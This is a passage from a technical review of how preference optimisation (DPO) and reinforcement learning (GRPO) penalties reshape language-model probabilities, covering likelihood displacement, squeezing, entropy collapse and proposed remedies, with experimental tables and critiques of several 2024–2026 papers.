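In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study the same fall in the preferred response's probability but trace it to the geometry of the model's representations. They call it likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

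Their simplest experiment has one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt gives a statement and asks whether the model agrees. After an epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten prompts. When the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the probability often went to words that meant the opposite:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Contrary words that gained |
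|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | *No* over *Never* | 0.85 → 0.01 | *Yes* |
| Gemma-2B | *No* over *Never* | 0.65 → 0.44 | *yes*, *Yeah* |
| Llama-3-8B | *Sure* over *Yes* | 0.98 → 0.39 | *Maybe*, *No*, *Never* |

Training models to prefer *Yes* over *No* also lowered the probability of *Yes*, from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, but the tokens that gained probability were variants such as lowercase *yes*. The results were similar without the supervised stage and with IPO, another preference loss, so displacement requires neither the supervised stage nor the original loss.

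Squeezing cannot explain these results, because it cancels when both tokens follow the same prompt. If training changed only the output layer, the preferred token's logit would rise, the rejected token's would fall, and the preferred token would always gain probability.

The displacement comes from the layers below the logits. A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector representing the context and the token's unembedding vector. Razin and colleagues simplify the network by treating each hidden vector as directly trainable. DPO then moves the hidden vector in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. The change in any other token's log-probability is proportional to the inner product of its unembedding with that direction, plus a term that is the same for all tokens.

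A toy case with two-dimensional vectors shows how *Yes* can win. Let the unembeddings be (1, 0) for *No*, (1, 1) for *Never* and (−1, −1) for *Yes*, and let the hidden vector start at (2, −0.5). The model gives *No* 61%, *Never* 37% and *Yes* 2%. Preferring *No* over *Never* moves the hidden vector along (0, −1), because the two words share their first coordinate and the subtraction removes it. The logit of *No* doesn't change, that of *Never* falls and that of *Yes* rises. After a move of 2, *No* has 77% and *Yes* 17%. After a move of 4, *No* has 38%, *Never* 0.4% and *Yes* 62%. The margin between *No* and *Never* has grown the whole time. (The example leaves the unembeddings fixed. Updating them too would help *No*.)

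In the squeezing analysis, probability moves to whatever the model already favoured, whereas here it moves to whichever token aligns with the difference between the two answers, even if that token started with a probability of only 2%.

### A score for similar pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues find that the hidden vectors of the two answers matter as well. They derive a score that they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same for the rejected one. Then

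CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term estimates how much the penalty on the rejected response also lowers the probability of the preferred one. The second estimates how much the preferred response's own reward raises that probability. The higher the score, the more the preferred response's probability should fall.

The CHES score simplifies a theorem in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to one. For updates to the output layer, each coefficient is the inner product of two vectors, one per position. Each vector is the one-hot vector of the token written at that position minus the predicted distribution. Suppose the model gives the same word 90% at a position in each response, but each response uses a different unlikely word there. The coefficient is then about 0.81. Penalizing the unlikely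 word in the dispreferred response raises the probability of the 90% word. If the hidden states at the two positions are similar, the same update also raises the 90% word in the preferred response and lowers the word actually written there, so CHES partly measures squeezing.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the higher a set's scores, the more probability the preferred responses lost. With the lowest scores, they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their last hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

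In pairs with high scores, the rejected response tended to be longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues attribute this to hidden vectors that nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the rejected response adds to the score. This test also does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of penalising more tokens when the rejected response is longer. They used a length-corrected version of the score in their next experiment.

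### When training to refuse reduces refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. They then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts.

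On those training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. The models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and training on each of those pairs penalised one refusal to reward another. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal did similar damage.

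This complicates the advice to use on-policy data. In Ren and Sutherland's account, most of the danger comes from penalising answers to which the model assigns low probability, but here the model generated both answers itself. Penalising likely text avoids the worst of the squeeze at that position, but the penalty can still spread to similar text, which in this case was the behaviour the developers wanted.

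Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Keeping all the data and adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about equally well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The remedy discards at least 85% of the data, which is acceptable when most pairs are near-duplicates but would waste useful data elsewhere. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of answers that came from many different models and had human labels.

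Razin and colleagues add that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement is probably benign in much ordinary use.

### When the two pushes cancel

Ren and Sutherland say that squeezing dominates when the two responses have dissimilar contexts. It cancels when the contexts are identical, and they leave the cases in between to future work. If only the output layer learns, we can use the decomposition to analyze these cases a little further.

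Take one position in each response, with predicted distributions p⁺ and p⁻, and look at the effect on some third position. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the inner products of its feature vector with those of the two trained positions. Leaving aside the direct changes to the two written tokens, the logits at the third position move in proportion to

k⁻·p⁻ − k⁺·p⁺

Where the responses share preceding text, the two terms are equal and cancel. Where the contexts differ but the model makes the same prediction p in both, (k⁻ − k⁺)·p remains. The model's predictions then become sharper at positions that resemble the rejected text and flatter at positions that resemble the preferred text. If the predictions also differ, the words the model predicts most strongly in the rejected text gain, and those it predicts most strongly in the preferred text lose.

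At the preferred position, k⁻ − k⁺ is the CHES score for a single pair of positions. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' norms, so this score can be positive only if the rejected position's feature vector has the larger norm. Likewise, the score for whole responses can be positive only if H⁻ has a larger norm than H⁺. H⁻ and H⁺ are sums over tokens, so their norms are usually larger for responses with more tokens. A penalty on a longer rejected answer can therefore outweigh the reward on a shorter preferred one. In this simplified picture, if the answers have similar numbers of tokens, the reward should usually outweigh the penalty at the preferred answer's own positions.

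Ren and Sutherland observed the opposite. The preferred answers lost probability while the top-ranked tokens at those positions gained it. Something outside the simplified picture must contribute, such as differences in length, the influence of thousands of other pairs, or changes in the lower layers. In the one-token experiments, the squeeze cancels exactly and the preferred word still loses probability, so changes in the lower layers can be enough. When a pair's answers are nearly identical, that similarity can therefore prevent squeezing and also cause displacement.

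### Damping the step at the output layer

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues try to weaken the squeeze by changing where the training step computes its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing method for ordinary training, first shifts the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. It aims to find parameters where the loss is low and stays low nearby.

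They find that this makes the squeeze worse for a negative gradient unless ρ is also negative. A negative ρ means computing the push as if the model had first taken a small ordinary step *towards* the penalised token. That imagined step flattens the distribution, which weakens the sharpening part of the update.

For small steps, the correction subtracts from each logit change a multiple of the probability change that the plain step would cause. With an illustrative multiple of 0.5, the step against *purple* raises the probability of *late* by 0.109η instead of 0.128η and lowers that of *purple* by 0.029η instead of 0.030η. The unwanted gain shrinks by about 15% and the wanted loss by about 3%, so the correction slows squeezing but doesn't remove it. The proof covers fixed features and sufficiently small steps, and the result that the penalised token's probability falls more slowly needs further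 conditions.

Luo and colleagues first confirmed the sign rule in a toy classifier with three classes. They then tracked probabilities during DPO on GPT-2 and on Pythia-2.8B with a summarisation dataset. In both, their method raised the probability of the preferred responses, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the growth of the most confident tokens. The full method nearly doubles the computation needed for training because it requires a second pass through the network, so they recommend shifting only the output layer, which adds almost none. They report consistent improvements over plain DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

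The paper treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon. Its theory freezes the features, so it covers only squeezing. It gives no reason to expect the method to protect *No* from *Yes* in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where the hidden vector causes the damage.

### Turning down easy negatives

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (a different Zhang from the one who introduced negative preference optimization), work on models that take images as well as text. They target what DPO's own factor misses, the rejected answer that is already very unlikely, which they call an easy negative. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by a weight

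w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor)/τ)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected response, ℓ_floor sets the level at which an answer counts as easy, and τ sets how gradual the change is. With a floor of −3 and a τ of 0.5, for example, a response averaging −1 per token gets a weight of 0.98, and one averaging −5 gets 0.02.

The weight w also affects the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response has its original probability, the rejected one has lost 50 nats, and β is 0.1. Under plain DPO the pair is already well separated, so the factor 1−a is only 0.007. If w is 0.02, the margin in the new loss shrinks to 1 nat and the factor rises to 0.475, about 70 times as large. The penalty on the rejected response is still small because it is multiplied by w, but the upward push on the preferred response returns to nearly full strength. For easy negatives, the loss is therefore close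 to ordinary training on the preferred response, which counteracts the downward push and which fades under plain DPO.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 72 billion parameters, and averaged the results over five runs. They scored captions for COCO, a standard image collection, with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions. Supervised training reached 136.5, DPO 136.9 and their method 142.6. On MMMU, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects, the scores were 71.8%, 71.1% and 74.6%, in the same order. In a separate comparison from the same starting model, the top token often held over 80% of the probability after DPO and 50–60% after their method.

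The abstract describes the weight as the main source of the improvement, but the paper's ablations suggest otherwise. Replacing the weight with a constant lowered the CIDEr score by only 1.1 points, while skipping the first training stage lowered it by 5.0 and letting extremely easy negatives back into the data lowered it by 5.2. Easy negatives therefore seem harmful, but removing them outright matters more than the smooth weighting. The training pairs also contain captions that GPT-4o had altered only slightly, which are unlikely to be easy negatives, so it is unclear how many easy negatives the weight had to handle.

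The first stage is supervised training with a mild constraint on the rejected answers. As written, the constraint penalises the model when the average negative log-probability of those answers falls below a threshold, so it pushes their probability down until they are unlikely enough and then switches off. Zhang and colleagues describe it as doing the opposite, keeping the rejected answers from becoming too unlikely. Ren and Sutherland instead raise the probability of the same kind of answer before DPO begins. Both papers report better results than the standard pipeline, but their models, data and measures differ too much to show whether raising or lowering the probability is better.

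## Negative updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model itself generates the penalised text, so penalties rarely fall on tokens whose probability is already near zero, which is the worst case for squeezing. Some training runs still collapse into repetition, and others into random text.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts, often eight, at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the one wrong attempt gets −2.65.

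Because the model changes while training reuses a batch of attempts, GRPO tracks every token's importance ratio ρ, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ inside a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. A penalised token gets the gradient-ascent update multiplied by |A|ρ. Once ρ falls below 1−ε, the gradient is zero and the push stops until the model writes new attempts. If the token has become more likely instead, the push keeps growing with ρ. Because ρ is the current probability divided by a fixed number, the penalty fades as the token disappears, much like a penalty on p. The next batch resets ρ to 1.

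### Why equal penalties cancel

Suppose training penalised every token the model sampled by the same amount, good or bad. Penalising token s changes the logits by η(p − e_s), where e_s is 1 at the penalised token and 0 elsewhere. The model samples each token with that token's own probability, so e_s averages to p, and the average change is

η(p − p) = 0

On average, the sharpening and the drops in the penalised tokens' probabilities cancel. After "The train was", the model writes *late* 70% of the time, and the penalty lowers the probability of *late* by 0.096η. In the other 30% of cases, the penalty falls on *full*, *early* or *purple*, and *late* gains 0.254η, 0.170η or 0.128η. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the loss and the total gain are both 0.067η.

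The same holds for every parameter in the model and for whole responses, because the gradient of a response's log-probability averages to zero over the model's own responses. Penalties on fresh samples have an average effect only if some samples get larger penalties than others. If A_i is the average advantage of the attempts that continue with token i, and Ā is the average over all attempts, the logit of i changes on average by

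η·p_i(A_i − Ā)

This treats rewards and penalties symmetrically. If a model solves a right-or-wrong problem with probability q, then without the division by the standard deviation, correct attempts get an advantage of 1−q and wrong ones get −q. YSS and colleagues show that correct attempts contribute (1−q)∇q to the average update, where ∇q is the gradient of the success rate. By the cancellation above, wrong attempts contribute q∇q. The two contributions point in the same direction and add up to ∇q. Wrong attempts therefore supply 10% of the average update on a problem the model solves 10% of the time, and 90% on one it solves 90% of the time.

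Individual updates can differ greatly from this average, though. Eight attempts at a problem soon diverge, so most positions occur only once in a group. If the one word sampled at a position is *purple*, nothing offsets the effect of penalising that unlikely token. Even at a position that all eight attempts share, *purple* turns up at least once in about 15% of groups. In those groups it receives at least an eighth of the penalties, rather than the average of a fiftieth. Later updates may offset the error, but only after the model has changed.

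### Stale samples

Reusing old attempts can break the cancellation even with unlimited samples. Suppose two words each had 50% probability when the model wrote its attempts but now have 70% and 30%, and training penalises all the attempts equally. The table gives the average change in the 70% word's logit under different weightings. The other word's logit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

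| Weight on each penalty | Weight for the 70% word | Weight for the 30% word | Change in the 70% word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio ρ itself | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No ratio | 1 | 1 | +0.20η |
| ρ, but never above 1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.06η |
| ρ, but never below 1 | 1.4 | 1 | +0.14η |
| GRPO clipping with ε = 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.21η |

Without the importance ratio, the old samples act like a fixed text in gradient ascent, and the model moves further away from their frequencies. The exact ratio removes this drift. Putting an upper or lower limit on the ratio brings part of the drift back, and words that have already gained probability gain more. GRPO's clipping instead pulls the model back towards the version that generated the samples, because it drops the penalty on words that have lost probability and keeps it on words that have gained.

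### Peak and valley tokens

YSS and colleagues sort sampled tokens into peaks and valleys by comparing each token's probability with S, the sum of squared probabilities that also appears in the first-order formula for a single step. A token is a peak if its probability is at least S and a valley otherwise. After "The train was", S is 0.537 and only *late* is a peak. In a flatter distribution with probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, S is 0.252 and the first two tokens are peaks.

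Their formula for the change in entropy H after a small step on sampled token s is

ΔH ≈ −ηA [p_s log p_s − Σ_i p_i² log p_i + H·(p_s − S)]

The bracket is zero or negative for every valley token. The proof holds the distribution fixed and treats the bracket as a function of the sampled token's probability x. The second derivative is 1/x, so the function is convex and never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The bracket is zero or negative at x = 0 and x = S, so it is also zero or negative in between. For the most likely token, the bracket is zero or positive.

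Penalising a valley therefore lowers the entropy, while penalising the top token raises it. Rewards have the opposite effects. For example, rewarding *purple* flattens the distribution because *late* loses 0.128η while *purple*, *full* and *early* gain.

Penalising a peak can lower entropy if the peak isn't the most likely token. YSS and colleagues give the example of probabilities 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14. The 0.40 token is a peak because its probability exceeds S, which is about 0.391, but its bracket is −0.008, so penalising it lowers the entropy slightly. They consider such cases rare.

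They also point out that the first part of the bracket, p_s log p_s − Σ p_i² log p_i, averages to zero over the model's own samples. The second part does too, since the average of p_s is S. In the train example, the model samples *late* 70% of the time, and penalising it raises the entropy by 0.146η, which contributes 0.102η to the average. Penalties on the three valley words contribute −0.102η. Equal penalties on fresh samples therefore leave the entropy unchanged on average, provided that training keeps both the tokens whose penalties raise entropy and those whose penalties lower it.

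### Training on one class at a time

YSS and colleagues tested the classification by training SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the maths problems in NuminaMath-LEAN. In each run they updated the model on only one of the four classes.

| Tokens used for updates | Predicted entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded peaks | Falls | Stable, but the reward soon stopped improving |
| Penalised peaks | Rises | Collapse, with increasingly random text |
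| Rewarded valleys | Rises | Collapse, with increasingly random text |
| Penalised valleys | Falls | Early improvement, then collapse into repetitive or generic text |

The entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four runs, and again in a repeat of the experiment on Qwen3-4B. That model started with lower entropy and didn't collapse straight away when trained on penalised valleys. In the attempts of all three models examined, valleys were much less common than peaks and occurred at positions where the model was far less certain.

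They then trained on combinations of classes. Training on all peaks collapsed quickly. Training on all penalised tokens learned fast and collapsed later, which they say agrees with what Zhu and colleagues observed in their 2025 study of training on failures. Training on all valleys was more stable, but it did worse than the standard method on SmolLM3-3B and only matched it on Qwen3-4B. Training on all rewarded tokens did about as well as the standard method and was the most consistently stable.

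The experiment confirms the entropy formula, but it explains less about why ordinary runs collapse. Updating only on penalised peaks raises entropy even when the rewards carry no information, because there are no penalties on valleys to offset the increase. Updating only on penalised valleys lowers entropy, since the penalties on peaks are missing. A full run includes both, so its collapse needs some other cause that makes one effect outweigh the other.

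Training on whole failed attempts does not have this built-in drift, because the update includes every sampled token in the attempt. On fresh samples, it moves the model on average in the same direction as training on whole successes. This is consistent with its fast early learning. The later collapse must come from noise, stale samples or step size.

Once a model writes random text, training on the rewards may not restore it. If rewards are right-or-wrong and every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so GRPO makes no update on that problem.

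### Keeping only the winners

Based on these runs, YSS and colleagues propose winner advantage policy optimization (WAPO), which removes the penalties. It samples groups of attempts and computes advantages as GRPO does, but updates only on attempts with a positive advantage. If no attempt at a problem beats the group's average, that problem contributes nothing to the update. WAPO keeps the upper clipping limit, so it stops pushing up a token in a winning attempt once the token's probability has risen far enough.

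They compared WAPO with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. DAPO uses different upper and lower clipping limits and averages over all the tokens in a batch. GSPO replaces the token ratios in each response with their geometric mean. OTT-QA and HotpotQA contain questions that require several searches, and the other two tasks are maths. Each cell gives WAPO's accuracy in per cent at its best checkpoint, followed by the best score among the three baselines.

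| Task | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | 37.4 against 27.6 | 29.6 against 32.6 | 13.7 against 10.5 |
| HotpotQA | 45.8 against 41.3 | 43.6 against 42.4 | 34.9 against 24.4 |
| Math-500 | 78.9 against 79.5 | 74.9 against 75.9 | 66.9 against 67.2 |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 62.0 against 65.2 | 57.6 against 58.8 | 42.8 against 44.3 |

WAPO came first in five of the six search comparisons and in none of the six maths comparisons, though it was never more than 3.2 points behind. This fits the formula for the average update. Scores were lower on the search tasks, and correct attempts supply most of the useful signal when success is rare. The models solve most of Math-500, so most of the useful signal there comes from failures, and WAPO discards it. YSS and colleagues give a similar reason for WAPO's slow start on maths, that its factor of 1−q shrinks the updates on problems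 the model already solves.

WAPO never collapsed in the 12 comparisons, whereas DAPO collapsed in six and GRPO in one. GSPO didn't collapse either, even though it trains on failures, so whether penalties cause collapse depends partly on how the method limits them.

Positive-only training can fail in other ways. YSS and colleagues also ran RAFT++, an earlier method that rewards correct attempts and divides each attempt's update by its length. Each token in a short correct attempt therefore gets a larger update than a token in a long one, and the model drifted towards answering with almost no reasoning. WAPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead.

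### What happens to rare penalised tokens

Three papers from 2026 changed how strongly training pushes down penalised tokens that are unlikely or have become less likely, and their results appear to conflict.

In *DISPO*, Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) use a loss in which the ratio ρ only weights the push and never switches it off, with separate limits on this weight for correct and incorrect attempts. In their standard setting, the weight on a penalised token can range from 0 to 101, so in practice it equals the ratio. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths with one side of that range closed at a time.

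In one run, the weight could not fall below 1, so training pushed at full strength on penalised tokens that had already become less likely. Accuracy collapsed and the responses shrank towards zero length. In the other run, the weight could not rise above 1, which limited the push on penalised tokens that had become more likely. That model collapsed into repetition, and its responses suddenly grew much longer. (One sentence in the paper's method section attributes the shrinking to too much suppression of the weight, but the ablation shows that it came from too little.)

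The two-word example includes both settings. In each, the word that has already gained probability is pushed up further, even though training penalises both words. This is consistent with the collapse in both runs, but it doesn't explain why one model stopped producing text and the other repeated itself. Karaman and colleagues suggest that the excessive penalties teach the model to give up on writing, but their ablation does not test this.

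Limits on the rewarded tokens had milder effects in these runs. Weights above 1 raised the entropy and weights below 1 lowered it, and too much of either gradually reduced accuracy. With all four limits tuned, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 61.0% of the 2024 AIME competition problems, compared with 50.2% for DAPO and 55.4% for a version of the same loss with a single pair of limits.

YSS and colleagues instead removed some of the downward pushes. They trained SmolLM3-3B on OTT-QA using DAPO with a lenient and a strict lower clipping limit. The strict limit blocked updates to more of the penalised tokens whose probability ratio had fallen, but that run collapsed, and its entropy was no lower. Stricter clipping also did not reliably stabilise Qwen3-4B with GRPO or Gemma3-4B with DAPO.

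Their explanation is that unlikely tokens have the most variable ratios, so clipping first removes the penalties on those tokens. These penalties lower the entropy, and the ones that raise it remain. The last row of the two-word table shows the same effect, with a clipped penalty that flattens the distribution. In line with this, the best setting they found for the GRPO baseline was an ε of 9, which makes the lower limit negative, so training never clips a penalised token.

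Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) studied much older samples in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*. They made 1,024 updates before sampling new attempts, while GRPO typically makes about four. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned steadily but levelled off early, because clipping removed more and more of the updates. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned quickly at first and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio on penalised tokens dropped sharply.

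To find out which updates did the damage, they marked every penalised token whose ratio had fallen below a very small threshold, such as one in 10,000, and called these triggers. They then left different parts of the failed attempts out of training:

- Leaving out only the triggers did not help, and the model still collapsed.
- Leaving out the other tokens after the first trigger kept training stable, even though the triggers themselves stayed in.
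- Leaving out everything after the first trigger, or the whole failed attempt, also kept it stable.

The triggers do little direct harm because each is weighted by its own ratio, which is tiny. The tokens after them cause the problem, because GRPO also weights each of those by its own ratio and doesn't account for how likely the model now is to reach that point in the text. Suppose token 50 of a failed attempt has a ratio of one in 10,000 and token 51 has a ratio of 0.9. Training still pushes token 51 down at 90% strength, although the model is now about 10,000 times less likely to write the text leading up to it. Fresh samples would almost never include that text, but the update still changes parameters that every other context uses, which is probably how it affects text that the model does write.

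| Study | Model and task | Change to the penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karaman and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, maths | Full push on tokens that have become less likely | Responses shrink to nothing |
| YSS and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B, search questions | No push on tokens that have become less likely | Collapse, with entropy no lower |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths, very old samples | No push on tokens that have almost vanished | Collapse continues |

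These results conflict less than they seem to, because a limit on the ratio has opposite effects in the first two studies. In DAPO, a token outside the limit gets no push, while in the loss that Karaman and colleagues use, it gets the same push as a token at the limit. One study therefore found that the full push was harmful, and the other found that removing the push was harmful. A push in proportion to the ratio lies between the two, and it is the only weighting in the two-word table that leaves the model unchanged.

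"Rare" also has different meanings in these papers. A valley token is unlikely compared with the rest of the current distribution, but its ratio may still be 1. A trigger has lost nearly all the probability it had when the model sampled it, however likely it was then. Unlikely tokens tend to have more variable ratios, so the two groups partly overlap.

Proportional weighting did not prevent collapse when Tian and colleagues trained a model on old samples, because it corrects each token separately and ignores the tokens before it. The resulting error is small after four updates but can be enormous after a thousand. Their remedy was to leave out any failed attempt that contained a trigger, which let them keep the long gaps between samples. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% across five maths benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for ordinary GRPO and 41.8% for GRPO with old samples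 and normal clipping. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.2%, below the 50.3% for ordinary GRPO, but training took less than half the time.

According to YSS and colleagues, removing penalties on unlikely tokens should raise entropy, yet the most stable runs of Tian and colleagues removed entire failed attempts. These runs were probably more stable because removing a whole attempt removes the penalties on likely tokens as well as unlikely ones, which preserves the balance between them better than clipping individual tokens does. This explanation remains untested because no one has yet varied the clipping rule and the age of the samples in the same experiment.

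### When penalties outweigh rewards

Search agents, which answer a question by repeatedly writing search queries and reading the retrieved documents, seem especially prone to collapse. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models on this task. They counted a run as collapsed when its reward came close to its peak and then stayed below 80% of that peak for five steps in a row. Under standard GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at step 40 of 205 and Qwen2.5-3B at step 292 of 410.

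The output first turned into a mixture of letters and odd symbols, and later into the same word over and over. Entropy rose and then fell sharply, so a single run went through both kinds of collapse. Penalties outweighed rewards during almost all of training. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the model kept moving away from well-formed text that happened to end in a wrong answer, without enough rewards to hold it in place.

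The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the imbalance must come from how training spreads them over tokens and turns, for example if failed attempts contain more tokens than successful ones. Equal penalties cancel when samples are fresh and plentiful, so this kind of imbalance matters more when there are few attempts per question and the text no longer matches the current model.

Wu and colleagues made three changes in turn to the training of Qwen2.5-7B. First, they moved the marker that opens the model's reasoning in every attempt into the prompt and stopped training on it, because successful and failed attempts pushed it in conflicting directions. Next, they reduced the penalty on search steps in failed attempts when those steps found documents that successful attempts also retrieved. By this test, about 44% of the penalised intermediate steps were probably correct. Finally, they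 scaled up the rewards on the answer turn to match the penalties.

| Version | Average F1 score | Outputs with perplexity above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.2 | Training collapsed |
| Marker moved to the prompt | 52.6 | 7.4% |
| Smaller penalties on useful searches | 56.3 | 6.7% |
| Rewards matched to penalties | 56.7 | 0% |

The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Text with a perplexity above 50 was almost always nonsense. Matching rewards to penalties removed this text but barely changed the F1 score, so a model can answer well on average while a fraction of its output is nonsense.

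In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, they applied only the scaling and varied its strength. Exact balance worked best. Weaker rewards led to damaged language and eventual collapse, and stronger rewards gave stable training with a lower final score. This result and the WAPO result could both hold, even though WAPO has no penalties at all, if balanced training beats winners-only training and winners-only training beats unbalanced GRPO. YSS and colleagues compared WAPO with GRPO and its variants, but never with a balanced version.

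Wu and colleagues also tested a method from Deng and colleagues, who had traced collapse in search agents to likelihood displacement in 2025. The method adds a term that keeps attempts with zero or positive advantage from losing probability, without weakening the penalties on bad text. It prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with average scores about two points below the balanced method's. On Qwen2.5-3B it never produced a usable model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a constraint too tight to let that model explore.

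### Losing variety without collapsing

A model's output can also become less varied while staying fluent. Huo and colleagues measure this with Pass@128, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. They argue that GRPO concentrates probability on answers that were already likely, so the model stops finding new solutions.

Their method, SPS, alternates GRPO with short rounds of training on the model's own attempts. They call these rounds inverse reinforcement learning, but the loss is close to that of ordinary training on three of every eight attempts, with a preference for unlikely ones. Most of the chosen attempts are failures, so SPS partly restores the probability of text that GRPO has just penalised. Ren and Sutherland did something similar when they trained on rejected responses before running DPO.

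In the most striking result, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with SPS on 3,000 questions reached a Pass@128 of 63.3% on BRUMO, a university maths competition, against 53.3% with GRPO. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three extra problems. Across the 30 comparisons in the main experiments, SPS beat GRPO in 16, tied in eight and lost in six. All six losses were with the 7-billion-parameter model, which did no better overall with SPS. In one of them, it scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME problems with SPS, against 73.3% with GRPO.

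The second stage is also very weak. It takes four steps per round at a learning rate a thousand times smaller than GRPO's, so it seems unlikely to reshape the distribution much. Huo and colleagues offer the log-probability of the model's top-ranked answers as evidence that SPS reduces squeezing. On the 2024 AIME problems, it was −122.4 after GRPO and −124.3 after SPS, nearly the same as before training. But on the 2025 problems, they report −115.0455817 for GRPO, GSPO and SPS alike. Three separately trained models would not agree to seven decimal places, so at least some of these numbers are probably wrong.

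The mathematical argument for SPS fails as well. Huo and colleagues start with a sequence m, lower its log-probability by an amount d while holding everything else fixed, and renormalise. Every other sequence j then has the probability

P′(j) = P(j) / (1 − P(m)(1 − e^(−d)))

The denominator is below one, so every other sequence becomes more likely by the same factor, as when software bans a token at decoding. If P(m) is one in a million, their probabilities rise by at most about 0.0001%. The paper wrongly concludes that nearly all of them become less likely, and its proof for single tokens contains the same error.

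The proof omits the sharpening move and the shared parameters, through which training changes the probability of a whole response. Even with both included, GRPO does not necessarily narrow the model's output distribution, because the updates from equal penalties on samples drawn from the current model cancel on average.

Rewards could cause the same loss of variety. YSS and colleagues found that rewarding peaks lowered the entropy without any penalties, and the reward stopped improving early. Huo and colleagues found that GRPO lowered Pass@128 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and mostly raised it for the larger one. They did not train on rewards and penalties separately, so it is unclear from their results which of the two narrowed the smaller model's answers.

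## How changed probabilities become bad text

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text by picking one token at a time and adding it to the context for the next. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested a 750-million-parameter model given only ordinary training. Under greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word runs in its continuations were repeats. When it sampled from its 50 most likely words, the figure was 1.6%, close to the 1.1% in human text.

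The choice of decoding method therefore affects how much damage a squeeze can do. A single step against an unlikely token raises the more likely of the other tokens most, so their ranking stays the same and greedy decoding picks the same token as before. Sampling does change, because the sharper distribution makes it behave more like greedy decoding, under which Xu and colleagues' model repeated itself.

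Text can go wrong when repetition makes further repetition more likely, when suppressing a word causes senseless ones to replace it, when common words lose probability, or when an odd token puts the model in a context that was rare in its training data.

### Repeats that reinforce themselves

Xu and colleagues measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a language model gives to its words. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, repeated each one 100 times, fed the result to the model and tracked the probability of every word in every copy. After a single copy, more than 90% of the words were more likely than they had been the first time. The probability kept rising with each copy until it levelled off.

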